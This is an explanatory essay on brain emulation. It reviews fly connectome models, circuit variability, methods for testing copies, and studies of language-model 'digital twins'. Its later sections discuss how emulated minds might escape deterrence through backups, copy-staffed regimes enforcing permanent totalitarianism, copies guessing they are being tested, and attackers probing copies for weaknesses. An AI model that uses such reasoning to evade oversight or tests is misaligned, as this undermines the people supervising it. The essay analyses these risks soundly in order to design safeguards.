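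Critics objected that most of the fly's behavior came from the simulated body rather than the brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed when it touches sugar, and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in walking can turn even faulty brain signals into normal-looking steps.

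In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a model of a roundworm's brain to a virtual fly's body to show how misleading realistic movement can be. They connected readings from the fly's legs and body at random to the model's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the model's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's.

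The sphinx's artificial network learned to use whatever signals it received, while Eon's staff relied on experiments showing which neurons make real flies turn, walk or groom. The fly's wiring may therefore have helped determine when the virtual fly stopped to groom, even though it didn't control how the legs moved. Repeating the demonstration with a shuffled connectome would be a useful check. Outsiders could not easily do this at the time, because Eon had released the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

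The connections in Eon's model never change, so the virtual fly cannot form lasting memories. The model also lacks hormones and most other internal states. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now works at Eon, agreed that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" when interviewed for The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*.

### A map with a nerve cord

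On 3 September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus announced a finished map of a male fly's central nervous system. It contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Unlike FlyWire, it includes the nerve cord, so modellers can trace signals from the eyes and ears to the neurons that drive the muscles.

Hobbyists quickly put the map to other uses. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports models that play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists others that play Minecraft, park cars and trade Bitcoin. One seemed to play Beat Saber, a game in which players cut flying blocks in time to music.

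The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these projects in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* He concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of the projects whose code was available don't run a full loop from sensation through the fly's wiring to movement. The Beat Saber model had learned one track, made little use of its visual input and failed on other tracks. Other projects added a trained program that could learn the task largely by itself, or retrained the connections so heavily that their origin in a fly hardly mattered.

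Mineault also points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess these values, borrow them from other studies or adjust them until the model works. Mineault still thinks the nerve cord could make a big difference, because it lets a simulated brain control a virtual body through the fly's own wiring.

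### How far the fly model is from an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues use seven scales, running from pure simulation to full emulation, to define a "minimal brain emulation". The 2024 fly model does well on some scales and very badly on others:

| Feature | Lowest level | Highest level | 2024 fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete, verified connectome | Connectome of one fly |
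| Neurons included | Small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Just over 90% of the brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, perhaps including cells other than neurons | Two: excitatory and inhibitory |
| Changes in connections | None | Strengthening, growth and pruning | None |
| Detail within each neuron | No spikes | Many compartments | Spikes, one compartment |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None |
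| Timing | None or very coarse | Microseconds or faster | Fine enough for spikes |

The fly model treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory cells. Most other brain models leave out neuromodulation too, partly because data is lacking. Researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals in these animals' brains, so they often can't tell which chemicals are present while an animal is behaving.

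Zanichelli and colleagues have separate scales for a model's output, including one for personality and one for how long the model can keep learning, from seconds to years.

### One circuit, many rhythms

The best evidence that wiring is not enough comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. A cluster of 26 to 30 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, controls the muscles that chew and filter food. It produces a fast rhythm for filtering, called the pyloric rhythm, and a slower, intermittent rhythm for chewing.

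More than 30 substances can change how this circuit behaves, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*. Some come from nearby neurons and others arrive in the blood as hormones. They alter the strength of synapses and the electrical properties of cells, so the same neuron may join different rhythms at different times. Blitz (2023) explains in *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons* that the resulting patterns can last from seconds to hours.

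A connectome of this circuit would look the same whichever rhythm the circuit was producing. A model built from the connectome alone might produce one of the rhythms, but the connectome wouldn't show when to switch to another.

Fly brains have the same problem. In *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017) studied the movements a developing fly makes to shed its outer layer. Several chemicals, released one after another, control the sequence of movements, acting as hormones in the body and as neuromodulators in the brain. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do poorly on circuits like this.

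A program could include these chemicals, but it would have to include them even for an animal whose entire stomach circuit has fewer than 52 neurons.

### Circuits that match until conditions change

Circuits with very different settings can also produce the same rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the pyloric circuit, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and cell properties. Many very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

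Living crabs vary in the same way. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the circuit's important settings differ two- to sixfold between animals. The rhythms are robust to large changes in temperature, acidity and other conditions, but they break down under extreme changes, in ways that reveal previously hidden differences between the crabs.

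For example, suppose the speed of a rhythm depends on the sum of two electrical currents. One crab has currents of 2 and 6, and another has currents of 6 and 2. Both have a total of 8, so nobody could tell them apart from recordings of the rhythm in cool water. If warming the water doubles the first current and leaves the second alone, the totals become 10 and 14, and the rhythms run at different speeds.

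In *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms*, researchers warmed crabs from 11°C to 28°C while recording their heart and stomach rhythms. Both sped up and then became irregular. The temperature at which the heartbeat became irregular, its top speed and its pattern of recovery differed from one crab to another.

A crab's history can be hidden in the same way. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* describes crabs caught after the winter of 2011–2012, when the sea was 6–8°C warmer than usual. Their pyloric rhythm was normal at low temperatures. When researchers heated the circuit, it kept working up to 36–37°C, well above the temperature at which it had failed in previous years. A model built to match one of these crabs in cool water could easily have left out the effect of months in a warm sea.

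Normal chemical conditions can also hide differences between animals. In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, moderate amounts of several neuromodulators acting together reduced the differences between crabs' rhythms. Tests under normal conditions may therefore be the least able to detect a badly made copy.

Some hidden settings matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* tested 100 model circuits that had different settings but similar rhythms, and found that they withstood changes to their synapses better than changes to the electrical properties of their cells. This is a problem for building a copy from wiring alone, because a connectome shows how many synapses there are but little about those electrical properties.

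For the same reason, a copied person could match the original in ordinary conditions but diverge under stress. Suppose engineers adjust the paramedic's copy until it matches recordings of her on quiet, well-rested days. Many combinations of settings might fit those recordings, but only some would also make the copy curt after ten hours without food. Recordings of her when she was hungry, exhausted or ill would narrow the choice. Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar point about brain models in general, and recommend combining passive recordings with experiments that switch neurons on or off.

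We don't know how much a circuit of about 30 neurons can tell us about a human brain. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that large brains should tolerate errors better, since artificial neural networks keep working after engineers remove or round off many of their connections. Another replies that the resulting errors are mostly independent, while a missing chemical signal could affect the whole brain in the same direction.

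The second commenter's distinction between random and systematic errors matters because random errors mostly cancel out. If 10,000 synapses are each wrong by about 10% at random, their average strength will be off by only about 0.1%, but if all of them are 10% too strong, the average will be off by 10%. A simulation of a large brain might therefore behave much like the original despite thousands of small scanning mistakes, but very differently if the engineers left out a neuromodulator.

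### A typical fly or a particular one

FlyWire maps the brain of a single fly, but nobody has shown that the 2024 model behaves like that fly. The experiments used other, specially bred flies, so the 91% figure measures agreement with the species' usual responses. The model also gives every neuron the same electrical settings, so it omits any differences in those settings that might have made the original fly unusually bold or greedy.

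This approach works partly because flies are alike. Mineault notes that their wiring follows much the same pattern from one fly to the next and drives much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A general model of a fly may therefore predict most flies' reflexes quite well, but we could learn little from a general model of a human about whether a particular paramedic is patient with frightened relatives.

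The Carboncopies Foundation argues that a model counts as an upload only if it carries a particular individual's memories or synaptic strengths. No fly model has passed a behavioural test for this. To run one, researchers would need to record an animal's habits, map the same animal's brain and then check whether the model behaved more like that animal than like others of its species.

Researchers are beginning to collect data that could test whether a model matches an individual animal. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines the brain activity and neural structure of the same zebrafish larva. If a model built from that structure predicted this larva's activity better than another larva's, it would have captured something specific to this larva. Matching its habits would be harder, and someone would need to have recorded them before the scan.

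## How a match could be tested, and how today's digital duplicates score

Nobody can yet compare a copied human brain with the original, but Linssen and Koene have proposed a way to do it. Researchers would give the original and the copy the same long series of tests and measure how closely the results match. If scanning destroys the brain, the original would have to take the tests before the scan.

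### Tests of the brain and of behaviour

Some tests would measure activity inside the simulated brain, including how often groups of neurons fire, how much the gaps between spikes vary, and how the network responds to a stimulus such as a sound. Researchers would need several measures, because a model can have the right firing rate but the wrong rhythm. Even a clear mismatch could be hard to interpret, since nobody can yet tell what most patterns of spikes mean. If the neurons in the paramedic's copy fire together slightly too often, researchers might not be able to tell whether that affects its temper.

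Other tests would measure behaviour and ability. Linssen and Koene suggest standard tests of memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding. In the Stroop test, for example, people see the word "red" in green ink and must name the ink's colour. Researchers would add tests specific to the person, such as questions about private memories and an exam in the person's profession.

The copy should match the original's scores, not beat them. Suppose the paramedic is dyslexic and makes 12 mistakes on a spelling test one week and 14 on a similar test the next. A copy that makes 13 mistakes is a good match, but one that makes none is not.

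Linssen and Koene recommend testing the copy as soon as it is made, because a mismatch then is probably due to the copying, while a mismatch a year later could have many causes. But tests on the first day can't show whether the copy learns and changes as the original would have. Brunet distinguishes between ten conversations spread over six months and ten thousand in one week. The longer test can reveal that a copy never changes, while the more intensive test can reveal that it contradicts itself.

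Researchers need to check the tests themselves. They can split a test in half to see whether both halves give similar results, and rerun the copy with a shorter time step to see whether its scores change.

Even a comprehensive set of tests would be "necessary, but not sufficient", according to Linssen and Koene. Clearly failing a reliable test would show that a copy differs from the original in some way, but a copy that passes might still differ in ways that nobody thought to test. There is also no agreed set of tests or established passing score.

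### How much agreement to expect

Suppose the paramedic repeats 80 of her 100 answers two weeks later, and her copy matches 68 of her first answers. Measured against her own consistency, the copy's normalised score is

68% / 80% = 0.85.

A score of 0.85 sounds high, but it depends on how easy the questions are. Suppose that giving the most common answer to every question would match 59 of hers. That strategy uses no information about her and still scores 0.74. A stricter measure is how much of the gap between 59 and 80 the copy closes:

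(68 − 59) / (80 − 59) = 0.43.

By this measure, the copy has captured less than half of what makes her answers predictably different from other people's.

A copy can also score too high by being more consistent than the original. Suppose the paramedic would say yes to a question nine times out of ten, with no pattern to the exceptions. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A copy that always says yes will agree with her 90% of the time, which gives it a normalised score of 1.10. A copy that says yes nine times out of ten will score only 1.00, although it is the better match. Researchers should therefore repeat the tests on the copy too, to see whether its answers vary as much as hers.

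### Testing for rare acts

Average scores say little about acts that are rare but serious. Suppose an ambulance service wants to be 95% confident that the copy would do something harmful in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful act in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A copy that commits a harmful act in 1 of every 1,000 trials has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 3,000 trials without one. So if the copy passes about 3,000 trials, the service can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. A hundred trials would be almost useless, because a copy with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass them all 90% of the time. If the service accepts one harmful act during the test, it needs about 4,700 trials for the same confidence.

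The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the copy will face. Three thousand versions of the same easy call would show little about how it would handle a difficult one. The result also doesn't show whether the copy matches the paramedic. At ten calls a day, she would need 300 days to handle 3,000, so we might never know her own rate that precisely.

### Varying hunger, fatigue and stress

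Researchers also have to test the copy while its simulated body is in states that could change its behavior, such as exhaustion. Suppose the copy acts harmfully in 1% of trials when it is exhausted and never otherwise. If it is exhausted in 5% of trials, it will act harmfully in about 1 in 2,000 overall, and researchers who run 3,000 trials will have a 22% chance of seeing no harmful act. If they kept the copy exhausted throughout, they would have only a 5% chance of missing the problem in 300 trials.

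Zanichelli and colleagues say tests of brain models should include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances. Crab circuits that match in cool water can behave differently when researchers warm them, so hunger, fatigue and stress are obvious disturbances to try on a copied person. Researchers should also combine the three, because hunger might make the paramedic curt only when she is already tired. Three levels of each would give 27 combinations.

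Researchers could easily put the copy in all 27 combinations, but getting the paramedic's results for comparison would be much harder. Twenty conversations in each combination would mean recording 540, and frightening or exhausting her just to fill the gaps would be unethical. Researchers would probably have to rely on recordings from her real shifts and accept that some combinations were missing.

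### Language models that answer as a particular person

Researchers can already test a much simpler kind of copy. They give a language model a person's interview or survey answers and tell it to answer new questions as that person would. They often call the result a "digital twin", though it isn't based on a scan of the person's brain.

The 85% score that Brunet cites comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, took a personality test and played games for real money, then repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The models had no access to the answers they had to predict.

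The 85% came from an early version of the study that used GPT-4o. A revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. It gives these results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances:

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
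| Model given age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given both the interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The model given both sources has a normalised score of 0.92. It closes about two-thirds of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency, so it has clearly learned something about individuals.

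Some questions are much easier than others. The older GPT-4o twins, working from interviews, gave the right marital status for 97% of people but correctly predicted only 47% of people's answers on whether most people can be trusted. People are likely to mention their marital status when they tell their life story, while trust is closer to a disposition.

The twins did worse when money was at stake. In five games, participants chose how much to keep, share or entrust to another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model given both interviews and surveys missed a person's choice by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, so the interviews and surveys didn't help. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but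 not how they behave when they have something to gain or lose.

The twins also overreacted to changes in a situation. In five experiments, researchers changed one detail of a scenario, such as whether someone had caused harm on purpose. The effects on the twins were usually in the same direction as the effects on the participants, but were typically about five times too large, partly because the twins' answers varied less. Twins based on Opus 5.5 also repeated their own answers far more consistently than people do, as a copy that always says yes would.

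### Correlations for each person and between people

Studies of digital twins report two kinds of correlation, which can give very different impressions of the same twin. The first measures whether a twin's answers rise and fall with its person's answers from question to question. The second measures whether, on a single question, the people who gave higher answers also have twins that gave higher answers.

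The first kind of correlation can be high even if the twin has no information about the person. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so if a twin does the same, its answers will correlate with almost anyone's. In Park and colleagues' study, GPT-4o twins built from interviews had an average correlation of 0.51 with their own person's choices across the five money games. But within each game, the correlation across people was between 0.03 and 0.12. The twins predicted fairly well which games make people generous, but they could hardly predict which people were more generous than others.

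The largest test of the second kind, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), reports 19 new studies with 1,784 people. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions for *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 2,058 Americans. The new studies covered subjects such as hiring by algorithm, privacy and sharing misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's responses and those of their digital twins averaged 0.20.

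Accuracy scores were also discouraging. On a scale where 1 is perfect, twins given all 500 answers scored 0.748, twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made little difference.

Peng and colleagues explain how twins can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their answers. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographic facts might answer 3 for both, which is off by 1 each time. Twins built from all the data might answer 3 and 5. The second pair of answers correctly shows who feels less in control, but each answer is still off by 1.

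The twins failed in fairly consistent ways. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they relied too heavily on demographic stereotypes. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or more extreme politics. They trusted other people and technology more than their originals did and knew facts that their originals didn't. They also did worse on questions where one answer makes a person look good. This would be a serious problem for a twin of the paramedic, because few people like to admit snapping at frightened relatives.

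Newer models with better information may avoid some of these errors. Park and colleagues checked 200 of their participants and found that Opus 5.5 twins given both interviews and surveys agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a model that had no personal information 64% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts were closer to the model with no information.

### How much of a person a twin captures

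Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tried to measure how much of what is particular to a person a twin reproduces. They divided each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer + person's general tendency + person's tendency on this question + noise

The general tendency is how far above or below average a person's answers are across all the questions. The tendency on a question is whatever else stays the same when the person answers that question again. For example, a person might like jazz more than most people do but coriander less.

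Ahn and colleagues estimated these parts from 49 questions in the Twin-2K-500 data that people had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the average answers, 39% was noise, 6% was general tendencies, and 55% was tendencies on particular questions. People's earlier answers captured 58% of the variation from tendencies on particular questions, while the digital twins captured about 10%.

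They also found that predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6% of people's own retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0%. The average beat the twins in three other datasets too. A twin can therefore have a normalised score close to 0.9 and still predict a person's answers less accurately than the average does.

The part the twins mostly missed is the closest these surveys come to measuring a disposition. A twin that captured only general tendencies could not distinguish a paramedic who is curt when hungry from one who is curt when contradicted. Survey questions are a poor substitute for real situations, though, so the 10% figure can't be applied directly to someone's temper.

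Park and colleagues got better results, with their best twins clearly beating a guess of the most common answer. They used a stronger model and added interviews, but the questions probably matter too. Ahn and colleagues' twins did much better on ten questions about support for government policies than on the others. The General Social Survey also has many questions about politics, religion and family, which a person's other answers can help predict. Twins seem to do best when they have already been given information closely related to the question.

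Training the models on people's answers doesn't reliably solve the problem. Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 75.2% by training a smaller model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. But Ahn and colleagues found that two trained models captured less of people's question-specific tendencies than the untrained versions did. In one case, the spread of answers became more realistic while the predictions for individuals got worse.

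### What a diary leaves out

The diary-trained language model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has the same problem. The paramedic's husband has noticed that she is curt when she is hungry. She may never have written this down, perhaps because she hasn't noticed it herself. If so, the model can't learn it from her diary.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins built from long-running household surveys, describes every digital twin as "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs fully captures a person. Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For the other half, the model had to rely mostly on general information about people.

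The closest test of the diary example used people's Facebook posts. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave each person's posts to four language models, which answered a 60-question personality test as that person. Having the posts did not consistently make the models more accurate. They did worst with people who had unusually high or low scores, often giving answers near the middle of the scale.

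When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a person's actual personality scores instead of their Facebook posts, its answers to the personality test broadly fitted those scores. So the main difficulty seems to be working out someone's personality from what they write. The four models are old by current standards, and people write Facebook posts for an audience, so a newer model given a private diary might do better.

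But a longer diary might not help much. Giving the models more posts did not steadily reduce their errors. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, about an hour and a half of conversation, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Adding survey answers to the full interviews helped more, probably because they covered different subjects. A short recording of the paramedic at the end of a long shift could help more than another hundred pages about her days off.

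### From language models to copied brains

The twins' low scores are not evidence that brain copying would fail, because a copied brain would not necessarily make the same mistakes. A language model can use only what someone has said or recorded, while a brain scan could capture the cause of a habit that nobody ever mentioned. If the scan and the simulated body were good enough, the paramedic's copy would be curt in the tenth hour of a shift even if nobody had recorded that habit.

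The high scores of today's digital duplicates aren't evidence that a brain copy would behave like the original. A language model can match most of a person's survey answers without neurons, hormones or hunger, so a brain copy could match them even with serious faults in how it simulated all three. A survey taken at a desk would be a weak test of whether the copy had the original's temper.

The results about people still apply to a brain copy. They show that individuals differ from the average in stable ways, mostly on particular questions, and that researchers can measure how consistent a person is. A faithful brain copy should reproduce much more of those differences than the twins did.

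A brain copy could also be biased towards the average if engineers couldn't measure the strength of a synapse or the number of receptors in a cell. They would probably use typical values instead, as the fly model does. With enough typical values, the copy might behave like a reasonable paramedic but not like this one, and still get a high normalised score.

Researchers could check for this by building a generic brain model from many people's scans and giving it the same tests. They could also check, as with a model of one particular animal, whether the copy matches the paramedic better than it matches her colleagues. Ahn and colleagues did something similar with digital twins. When they paired the twins with the wrong people, the small link between the twins' answers and individual differences almost disappeared.

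## Whether checks on copies would need to differ from checks on people

Suppose the paramedic's copy passes its tests and starts answering emergency calls by phone. While she was alive, her employer relied on checks as well as her character. A supervisor listened to some of her calls, a doctor had to approve certain drugs, and she knew she could lose her licence or go to prison for a serious offence. The copy has her character, but those checks also depended on facts about her life, such as that she could be in only one place and could die only once.

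One answer is that the copy needs the same checks as the original, because it has a human character. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon describes emulations as a "relatively known quantity" compared with other kinds of AI, since they would have human values. Fairness also supports this answer. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they run on. But they add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that easily copied minds may need different rules about reproduction.

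A second answer is that copies need stricter checks, because a flawed one could do more harm. If a paramedic takes ten calls a day and makes a dangerous mistake in one call out of 10,000, she makes one about every 1,000 days. A thousand copies of her, each taking as many calls, would together make about one a day. A thousand human paramedics might make as many mistakes in total, but their faults would differ, and managers could retrain the worst of them. The copies would all have the same fault, though anyone who found it in one would know to look for it in the rest.

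A third answer is that copies need different checks. In the abstract of *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom point out that many of our moral practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. We can judge how far this applies to supervision by asking what would happen to each thing that keeps people in line if a person had backups and duplicates and could run at any speed.

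### Punishment and backups

Let p be the chance that the police catch a thief, L the cost of the penalty to the thief and G the gain from the theft. If the thief weighs nothing else, the threat of punishment works when

pL > G.

Imagine that the paramedic could steal drugs worth $5,000, with a 10% chance of being caught. If prison and the loss of her career would be as bad for her as losing $200,000, the expected penalty is $20,000 and the theft isn't worth it. Suppose her copy faces the same choice, but the penalty is deletion, after which its operator will restore a backup from an hour before the theft. If the copy thinks of this as losing an hour, worth perhaps $50, the expected penalty is only $5.

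This assumes that the copy sees the backup as its own future, and not everyone would. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer the view that the person dies. A copy that agreed with the second group might fear deletion as much as the paramedic feared death, even with a backup.

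Fear of punishment is also only one reason people obey the law. If the paramedic never stole because she would have been ashamed to, her copy would be ashamed to steal too. Backups change the behavior of someone who was tempted but held back mainly by fear.

In Shulman's most extreme example, two powers each have weapons that could destroy the other, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see attacking as a 90% chance of death. But members of a "superorganism", a group of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, could treat the loss of 90% of the group as routine, because new hardware would soon let them replace everyone. The threat of retaliation might still deter them if it put the hardware or the saved copies at risk.

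A court could restore the penalty by punishing the backup as well. Bostrom and Shulman note that we already hold people responsible for what they did when they were younger, and suggest that closely related copies might share responsibilities in a similar way. The backup may resemble the thief more than a woman of 50 resembles herself at 20. But a woman punished at 50 for a theft she committed at 20 remembers doing it, while the backup has never stolen anything.

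Bostrom and Shulman suggest that when a group's members don't fear personal punishment, sanctions may have to target the group's goals or the people who created its members. For example, a court might fine the ambulance service that runs the copies. This seems fairer than punishing a backup, and it would give the service a reason to supervise its copies. A fine would do little good if the service had no money or no longer existed.

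Prison sentences for copies would need a rule about how fast the copy runs. A year in prison would last a thousand years for a copy running a thousand times faster than a person, and less than nine hours for one running a thousand times slower. In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg raised the related question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can take part in non-digital society. Prison also protects the public by keeping offenders away from their victims. Pausing a copy would do this well, unless duplicates with the same plans were still running.

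### Needing other people, growing old and being in one place

People who want to do harm on a large scale usually need help. If a manager at an ambulance service wants to hide a series of deaths, several clerks may have to alter records, and one of them may refuse. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that institutions have had to delegate work to humans, whose goals often differ from the institution's. If clerks could be copied, the manager could fill every position with copies of the most obedient one.

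Shulman describes the same possibility for a whole country. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy from a few saved copies, and perhaps assign one copy to watch every other resident. Shulman says this could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The copies might behave exactly like their originals in either case.

A copy depends on other people more than a human does, because somebody has to supply its computer and electricity. An operator who distrusts the paramedic's copy can switch it off. Linssen and Koene, who want to protect copies from abuse, suggest that the law could give emulated people ownership of the hardware they run on, just as we own our bodies. This would help protect copies, but it would also take away the simplest way to stop a dangerous one.

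Old age and death end every human career. A copied judge could stay in office for centuries, and if its mind became inflexible, as Hanson expects, someone could restart it from a backup made when the judge was 50. Term limits could replace ageing as a check, but they would have to cover all the judge's copies together. They would also have to count the copy's own time, since a copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience a ten-year term as 10,000 years.

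A person can also do only so much work in a day. One hundred copies running a thousand times faster than people would do 100,000 days of work in one day, or about 274 years' worth. Checking 1% of it would take a human reviewer 1,000 days, if checking took as long as doing the work. Salamon sees an advantage in this speed. The United States was about four years ahead in developing the atomic bomb, and a similar lead would give copies running a thousand times faster 4,000 years to design safety measures. But the leader could instead use that time to design weapons.

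Elections have the same problem with numbers. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we will have to either regulate their creation or change "one person, one vote". Perfect copies of a sincere voter would cause this problem as much as flawed ones.

### Copies that check copies

If human reviewers are too slow, an obvious solution is to have copies review each other's work. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a dangerous error 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

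0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. If they are identical copies in the same situation, they may all miss it together, which would happen once in a hundred cases. The second and third reviewers would then add nothing.

*Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) describes the limiting case, in which identical emulations live in identical, isolated environments and receive the same random numbers, so everything happens in the same way in each. Kent uses this case to ask whether repeating a life adds value to the world. If these emulations served as a panel of reviewers, they would all reach the same verdict, so the panel would catch no more errors than a single reviewer.

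In practice, copies reviewing a case would probably differ a little, because each would have its own random noise and different recent experiences. Even a small overlap in their errors would matter. Suppose that 0.1% of cases contain something the paramedic always misses, such as a drug interaction nobody taught her, and that the rest of her 1% failure rate comes from random slips. Three copies of her would all fail in about 1,000 cases per million, instead of the one expected if their errors were independent. Human colleagues have overlapping training too, so one in a million is also too optimistic for them, but they are less likely to have all the same gaps in their knowledge.

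The best remedy is to use copies of different people, but Kent notes that scanning one brain and copying the result many times would probably be cheaper than scanning many brains. An employer could instead try to vary the copies, for example by hiding each one's conclusion from the others or giving one the documents in a different order. This might reduce shared slips, but none of the copies would learn about the drug interaction from it.

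Shared weaknesses are especially dangerous when someone is looking for them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on exact copies to find psychological vulnerabilities, then exploit them in every related copy. A con artist who phones the living paramedic gets one attempt, and that attempt may make her suspicious. Someone with a stolen copy could try thousands of stories on it, resetting it after each failure, then use the most successful one on all the copies at work.

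### Choosing whom to copy

Several proposals aim to prevent trouble by choosing the right person to copy. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) recommends selecting the first volunteers as carefully as NASA chose its first astronauts. Applicants aged 21 to 65 would first submit health information and a short essay, then take tests of personality, values and intelligence. The researchers would deliberately make the tests rather tedious to discourage the half-hearted. The finalists would live with each other and the research team for as long as the budget allowed.

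The ideal volunteer would be friendly, charitable, averse to conflict and not very interested in power. Feygin and colleagues would exclude people with significant brain injuries, convictions for violent crime, or certain psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They would also exclude the researchers and their close relatives, who might feel pressured to volunteer.

Living with the finalists should reveal more than a questionnaire, since few people can keep up an act for months. But every finalist would still have a body, a need for other people and a fear of prison. Someone who is kind only because cruelty is risky could behave just like someone who is kind regardless, and the difference might appear only in a copy with backups. It would help to find out how the finalists had treated people who depended on them when nobody else was watching.

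Some of the criteria are also doubtful. Feygin and colleagues offer no evidence that the diagnoses on their list would predict how a copy behaves, and plenty of people with bipolar disorder are kind and reliable. An aversion to conflict might be a fault in a reviewer, who sometimes has to report a colleague. Their suggestion to choose several people from different backgrounds seems more useful. They suggest it partly so that more people will accept the copies, but the reviewers would also have different blind spots.

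Selecting whom to copy may matter a great deal if some people's copies would be more trustworthy than others'. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay, concludes that some people's copies, but not everyone's, would act on behalf of their originals in the vast majority of circumstances. It also says that torture could probably force almost any copy to act against its original. Selection could not prevent that, so there must also be checks on the people who hold the copy.

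### Testing, resetting and inspecting

Shulman proposes putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers examine the emulation software directly. This could be far more thorough than any background check on a human, and whatever observers learned about one copy's loyalties would initially apply to every duplicate. The 3,000-trial test for rare harmful acts would take 300 days of the paramedic's calls, but a copy running a thousand times faster than her could finish it in about seven hours. Researchers could also reset the copy after each trial so that it didn't learn to recognise the tests, though it might still guess that it was being tested.

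Shulman suggests that copies agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh duplicates, to keep them from drifting after passing their checks. Like daily resets, this would also stop them from learning, so it would suit a copy that reviews a single document better than one that has to get to know its patients.

Salamon describes a system in which people test a copy, restart it from the beginning, test it again and confine it to a carefully chosen role. She compares this to the Panopticon, a design for a prison in which inmates never know when a guard is watching. She calls the system dystopian and accepts that moral objections might prevent anyone from building it.

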